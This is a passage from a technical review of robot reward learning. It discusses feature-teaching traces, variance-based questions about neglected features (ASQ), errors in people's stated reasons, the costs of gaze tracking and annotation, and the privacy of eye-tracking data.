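4. The robot adds φ to its list, returns to the original push to decide how much the feature matters, and plans a new path.

The third step uses the same kind of formula as the comparisons:

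$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Every pair of states along a trace is a training example. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 741 pairs, so a few arm movements can teach a feature.

Twelve people tried this in a simulator, giving ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer to expert-taught features than to random ones. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than rewards learned directly from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. The participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach every feature separately before the robot learns how to combine them.

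Traces can be ambiguous too. If every trace moves upwards as it moves away from the laptop, the network could learn height instead of distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore recommend traces in many directions and from different heights. Even so, correlations in the robot's 27 numbers made it hard to train on positions and orientations together, so they used one or the other.

The trigger in the first step is a bigger problem for causal confusion, because the robot asks for help only when its features cannot explain the correction. If a misleading feature explains the correction as well as the true one would, the robot never asks.

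### Asking about whatever varies

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find the right question from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, ASQ, assumes that people control the features they attend to. If someone carries a cup at the same angle every time but passes the laptop at very different distances, the demonstrations say more about the angle than about the laptop. For each feature i, ASQ calculates the variance over n demonstrations:

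$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\phi_i(\tau_j)-\bar\phi_i\right)^2$$

where φ_i(τ_j) is the feature's total along demonstration j and φ̄_i is the average of these totals. If the values for the cup's angle are 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30, the variance is 0.5. If those for the laptop are 10, 45, 25, 60 and 35, it is 362.5.

A variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who either pursued or ignored each feature and recorded the typical variances. GPT-5.2 first removes features that a typical person would not care about in the task. ASQ then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variances.

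The robot names the resulting feature in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the reward, the robot relies mostly on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the original ones for the other features.

In simulation, ASQ started from ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features and requested up to five more. It generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features did. But the simulated demonstrators followed the same model that had produced the reference variances, so ASQ had an accurate reference for how neglected features would vary.

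In the test with people, 12 participants gave a real robot arm three demonstrations per task under each condition. The robot either asked for a demonstration without explanation, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the reward of the paths the robot chose, scaled so that the range of rewards across all test paths is 1.

| Robot's request | Change in reward |
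|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| Shows its own path | −0.016 |
| Names the feature | +0.021 |
| Names the feature, but all demonstrations count equally | −0.017 |

The gain is small and depends on the weighting. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it the robot has no information about what people were attending to. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit comes largely from knowing how to interpret the demonstrations, and there is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the variance could be used to find that feature.

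Naming the feature did not make the request clear to everyone. Some participants responded by keeping the cup as far from the laptop as possible, while others showed how close it could safely come. Workload was about the same under all three conditions. Five people preferred seeing the robot's path, and five preferred the explanation.

### Neglect or indifference

A person who doesn't care about the laptop will also pass it at varying distances. ASQ's model of the demonstrator shows why variance cannot separate the two cases:

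$$P(\tau \mid \theta,\beta)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here θ_i is how much the person cares about feature i, and β_i is how much attention they give it. Only their product appears, so caring without attending (1 × 0) predicts the same behaviour as attending without caring (0 × 1). Merker and colleagues acknowledge this and present the request for new demonstrations as the way to tell the two apart.

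Their experiments did not test whether it can. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered and reminded them before each condition. In the simulations, the demonstrators also cared about every feature except the distractors, which GPT-5.2 was meant to remove. The experiments were therefore set up so that high variance meant neglect. With real users, the language model would decide which features count as neglected, and unusual preferences would cause the same problem as in FLEX.

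A person who is indifferent to the feature also has no good way to answer the request. If asked to focus on the laptop, they will probably do something deliberate about it, and ASQ will count that as strong evidence of a preference. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. A feature question would be more useful here than for searching a long list, because the variance has already narrowed the candidates and a "no" would save the person several demonstrations.

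Low variance can be just as misleading. In the recordings of the tidying robot, every cube was red, so the colour of the objects the person put in the box never varied. ASQ would treat that as careful control and would not generate a question about colour. It is designed to find features that people neglected, whereas causal confusion often involves features that stayed constant or always accompanied the right action.

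### When people are wrong about their reasons

People can't select a feature that is missing from the list, and their answers about listed features can be wrong. Suppose the learner asks about one of the eight candidates at random, only one of which matters, and people answer correctly 90% of the time. The learner receives a correct "yes" with probability 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1125 and a mistaken one with probability 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.0875, so a feature that gets a "yes" is the right one only about 56% of the time.

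Most of these studies could not measure how often people are wrong about their own reasons, because the researchers supplied the reasons. Peng and colleagues gave participants a formula for scoring mushrooms, and Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach. Such studies test whether people can communicate a reason they already know. They don't cover people who don't know their reasons, such as the shoppers who chose among identical stockings by position.

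Repeating the question would not help with a mistake of this kind, since the person would probably give the same answer, but asking for an action could. If a driver says that the dashboard light doesn't matter, a simulator can switch the light on in an otherwise unchanged scene and record whether the driver brakes. Suppose such a test is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the driver's. If its result agrees with the "yes" in the example, the probability rises from 56% to 92%.

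## What each signal costs in time and equipment

A driver needs only a few seconds and no equipment to answer that the dashboard light doesn't matter. Recording the driver's gaze adds almost no time to the drive, but it requires an eye tracker, and a laboratory model can cost up to $40,000, the equivalent of 1,600 hours of work at $25 an hour.

### The price of an eye tracker

| Tracker | Dataset | Type | Samples per second | Approximate price |
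|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLink 1000 | Atari-HEAD | laboratory tracker | 1,000 | $25,000 to $40,000 or more (current Plus model) |
| Tobii Pro Spectrum | GazeAct | attached to a screen | 300 | $20,000 to $40,000 or more |
| Gazepoint GP3 HD | GABRIL | mounted under a monitor | 60 or 150 | $850 for the basic GP3 |
| Pico 4 Enterprise | GazeMani | inside a virtual-reality headset | 30, matched to the camera | not available |

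*Leveraging Human Reading Behavior for Keyphrase Extraction* (Zhang, Yan and Yu, 2026) estimated the EyeLink and Tobii prices from vendors' information, published quotations and market estimates. Such figures vary a lot. *A Comprehensive Framework for Eye Tracking* (Chhimpa, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the EyeLink 1000 Plus at only $10,000. The GP3 price also comes from that paper, and the GP3 HD probably costs more. The *Comprehensive Guide to Eye Tracker Prices* from iMotions, which resells trackers, attributes the lack of clear prices partly to academic discounts. It places virtual-reality headsets in the middle of a range from just under $1,000 to more than $70,000. GazeMani's operators needed a headset to control the robot anyway, so the tracker inside it may have added little to the cost.

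A cheap tracker can be accurate enough for a gaze loss. iMotions' *Gazepoint GP3 HD* lists the tracker's error as 0.5 to 1 degree. GABRIL's drivers sat 65 cm from a 23.8-inch monitor, so if the picture filled the screen, the error was between three and seven pixels in the 320-pixel-wide image. The bumps in GABRIL's driving gaze maps have a width setting of 30, presumably also in pixels, so a more accurate tracker would have changed the maps very little.

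*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* describes a test in which trackers under $1,000 lost more data than expensive ones, although their accuracy was comparable. An ordinary webcam costs at most $200, but Zhang, Yan and Yu's published totals for webcam recordings of ten people reading work out at between 9 and 25 usable gaze points a second, depending on the reader. At the lower rates, a policy that acts 20 times a second would often have no gaze point for a frame.

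### What is free about gaze

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze "freely available" because people move their eyes anyway, but they also say it may be costly to collect. Both descriptions are fair. The demonstrator has no additional task, so most of the recording time would have been needed even without a tracker. GazeAct's demonstrations total roughly 100 hours, or five hours per participant, and GazeMani's total 6.4 hours. Recording gaze adds the work of calibrating the tracker and matching gaze to the robot's images, and some data is lost.

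Calibrating the tracker means recording how a person's eyes look when they fixate known points. For Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues calibrated with 16 points at the start of each trial and measured the error with the same 16 at the end. If each point takes two seconds, this adds about a minute to a 15-minute trial, or just over eight hours across the dataset's 471 trials. Players also had to rest for at least 15 minutes between trials, which nearly doubled the time they had to set aside, although they could do something else during the breaks.

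Pani and colleagues needed only five calibration points per participant at the start of each day's shift. A headset can stay accurate for longer than a tracker that isn't worn, as long as it doesn't slip. The procedure in *GazeBaseVR, a large-scale, longitudinal, binocular eye-tracking dataset collected in virtual reality* (2022) therefore skips calibration before some tasks, but repeats it whenever someone takes the headset off. It allows up to three attempts to bring the error below one degree, then continues even if the third fails.

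Even an expensive tracker loses samples. At 1,000 samples a second, Atari-HEAD's 117 hours would yield about 421 million samples, but the dataset has 329 million usable ones, or 78%. This loss is not very serious, because a policy needs only one gaze point per frame and the average frame has 41 samples. A frame with fewer than ten samples usually means that the player blinked, and Zhang and colleagues' data files list the percentage of such frames in each trial.

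Researchers also discard whole recordings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues removed episodes because of distraction or poor demonstrations, but they don't report how many. Only the episodes removed for distraction are lost because of gaze collection, since poor demonstrations would be a problem without a tracker too.

Matching gaze to the robot's cameras takes engineering time, most of it spent once. For GazeAct, an electrical signal started the tracker and the robot's recording together, and synchronised clocks matched each gaze sample to a camera frame. The researchers photographed a chessboard pattern to locate each camera. Checking the transfer between views took more manual work. Zhou and colleagues converted the headset's gaze directions to image pixels once, after recording, so training needed no information about the headset.

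Researchers cannot record a demonstrator's gaze after the demonstration. They can track other people's eyes as they watch the recordings, as Pani and colleagues did for simulated robot tasks, but this is a separate task that takes each viewer at least as long as the recording lasts. At least four people watched each of BDD-A's driving clips, which total 3.5 hours, so the viewing took at least 14 hours.

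### Time to mark, explain and answer

In the EXPAND experiment, trainers gave 16% fewer judgements when they also marked objects. If the sessions were equally long, marking added about 19% to the time per judgement, but an object tracker did much of the marking. Clicking on several things in an unmarked image without a tracker would take longer, and tracing their outlines would take longer still.

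To write a reason for an action, an annotator has to watch the action and then type. BDD-X has about 26,000 annotated actions in 77 hours of video, or one every 10.7 seconds. If an annotator watches each stretch once and types a 20-word description and explanation at 40 words a minute, each action takes about 41 seconds and the whole dataset takes nearly 300 hours, without any pausing or rewinding. Demonstrators can avoid most of this time by explaining their actions aloud as they perform them, as the drivers in the London commentary recordings did, but talking could affect how they perform the task.

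Feature questions took an average of 7.2 seconds to answer in Cakmak and Thomaz's kitchen experiment. That time does not include writing the list of features, which someone who knows the task has to do first.

Vision-language models can produce attention annotations and explanations without an annotator, but checking their work still takes time. People wrote or checked roughly 10% of the 700,000 labels for *Alpamayo-R1*. If each label took one minute, that would have taken nearly 1,200 hours.

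### Ten more hours

Suppose a laboratory has 600 robot demonstrations, 15 for each of 40 tasks, which is as many as one GazeAct participant recorded. Each lasts 30 seconds, so at 30 frames a second they contain 540,000 frames in total. The laboratory already owns an eye tracker, has finished the engineering and can pay for ten more hours of human work. The times below are assumptions, except for the 7.2-second answer, which is rounded up to ten seconds to allow for reading the question.

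| Ten hours spent on | Assumed time | What they buy |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | 60 s each, half of it to reset the scene | 600 demonstrations, or 540,000 frames with actions |
| More demonstrations, with gaze | the same, plus 50 minutes for set-up and calibration; 10% discarded | 495 demonstrations, or 445,500 frames with actions and gaze |
| Watching the old demonstrations with a tracker | 35 s each, with the same set-up time and losses | 849 usable viewings, or 1.4 per demonstration |
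| Marking frames | 15 s each | 2,400 frames, or 4 per old demonstration |
| Written reasons | 60 s each: 30 s to watch and 30 s to type 20 words | 600 reasons, or 1 per old demonstration |
| Feature questions | 10 s each | 3,600 answers, or 90 per task |

Under these assumptions, recording gaze reduces the number of new demonstrations from 600 to 495, a loss of 17.5%. Set-up and calibration account for 50 of the lost demonstrations, and discarded recordings for the other 55. Almost every frame in the remaining demonstrations has a gaze point. Marking provides far fewer labelled frames, only 0.4% of those in the old demonstrations, and the number depends heavily on the time spent per frame. Ten hours would yield 7,200 marked frames at five seconds each, but only 600 at one minute each.

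The laboratory might not need all ten hours for marks or questions. Liang and colleagues marked ten frames per task and had a network predict the rest. For 40 tasks, that would be 400 frames, or an hour and 40 minutes of marking. If the robot's state has 19 numbers, as in Masked IRL, asking about every number for every task takes 760 questions and just over two hours. The laboratory could use the remaining time to ask a second person, which would help catch misunderstandings.

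A gaze recording covers only the demonstration during which it was made, while an answer about a feature can apply to every demonstration of a task. Doubling the number of demonstrations per task would therefore double the hours of gaze recording but add no feature questions, unless the new demonstrations introduced something that wasn't on the list. Not every demonstration needs a gaze recording, though, given GABRIL's result with 20% of the gaze data.

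Using a model to select the relevant objects, as AutoFocus-IL does, would change the budget for marking. Suppose the software cuts each old demonstration into six stretches and sends the model one query per stretch, plus one to describe the whole demonstration. The resulting 4,200 queries would cost $42 at an assumed cent each. If a person then spent ten seconds checking the objects selected for each of the 3,600 stretches, the checking would take ten hours and cost $250 at $25 an hour.

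Checking a random sample of 400 selections would take 67 minutes. If about 10% of the selections were wrong, the sample would estimate the error rate to within three percentage points, but most of the errors would remain in the data. The demonstrator should do the checking where possible, because someone else may approve a selection that seems sensible but misses the demonstrator's real reason.

The comparison changes if the laboratory has to buy the tracker. If wages are $25 an hour, a Tobii Pro Spectrum costs as much as 800 to 1,600 hours of work, a basic GP3 as much as 34 hours, and a $200 webcam as much as eight. Even the GP3 costs more than three times the ten-hour budget, so buying one makes sense only if the laboratory expects to record much more data. *Robust Camera-Based Eye-Tracking Method Allowing Head Movements* notes that professional trackers often require specialised training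 to operate, which also takes paid time.

### What gaze records can reveal

A gaze recording contains information about the person being recorded as well as the location of the pedestrian or the cup. Chhimpa and colleagues describe how researchers use pupil size and blinking to assess tiredness, attention and emotional reactions. Their survey also lists two studies that combined eye tracking with recordings of brain activity, one to diagnose autism in children and the other to detect depression. These studies are a reason to treat gaze data from robot demonstrations as sensitive, although they do not show that such data would be enough for a diagnosis.

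The amount of detail varies between datasets. Atari-HEAD's public files include a code for each player, all the gaze positions for each frame and the time the player took to act. Someone could use these files to compare how quickly the four players make decisions, which is unrelated to training a policy. GazeMani stores one smoothed gaze point per camera frame, which leaves out much of the fine detail of eye movements.

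In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers gaze data if someone can link it to a person. It still applies when researchers replace names with codes but keep the key. Researchers need a legal basis for collecting the data, such as consent, and must tell participants what it is for. They must also collect no more than that purpose requires and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Stricter rules apply to health data and to biometric data used to identify people, so a laboratory that used gaze to recognise its operators or infer a medical condition would need a further justification, such as explicit consent.

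For a gaze loss, one point per frame is often enough, so a laboratory could delete pupil sizes and the samples between frames. However, researchers could use the full recording, for example to redo GazeAct's transfer between cameras with better software. Chhimpa and colleagues recommend encryption and processing on the recording device, which reduce the risk while the laboratory holds the data. Neither helps once a dataset is public, because a participant who withdraws consent cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.
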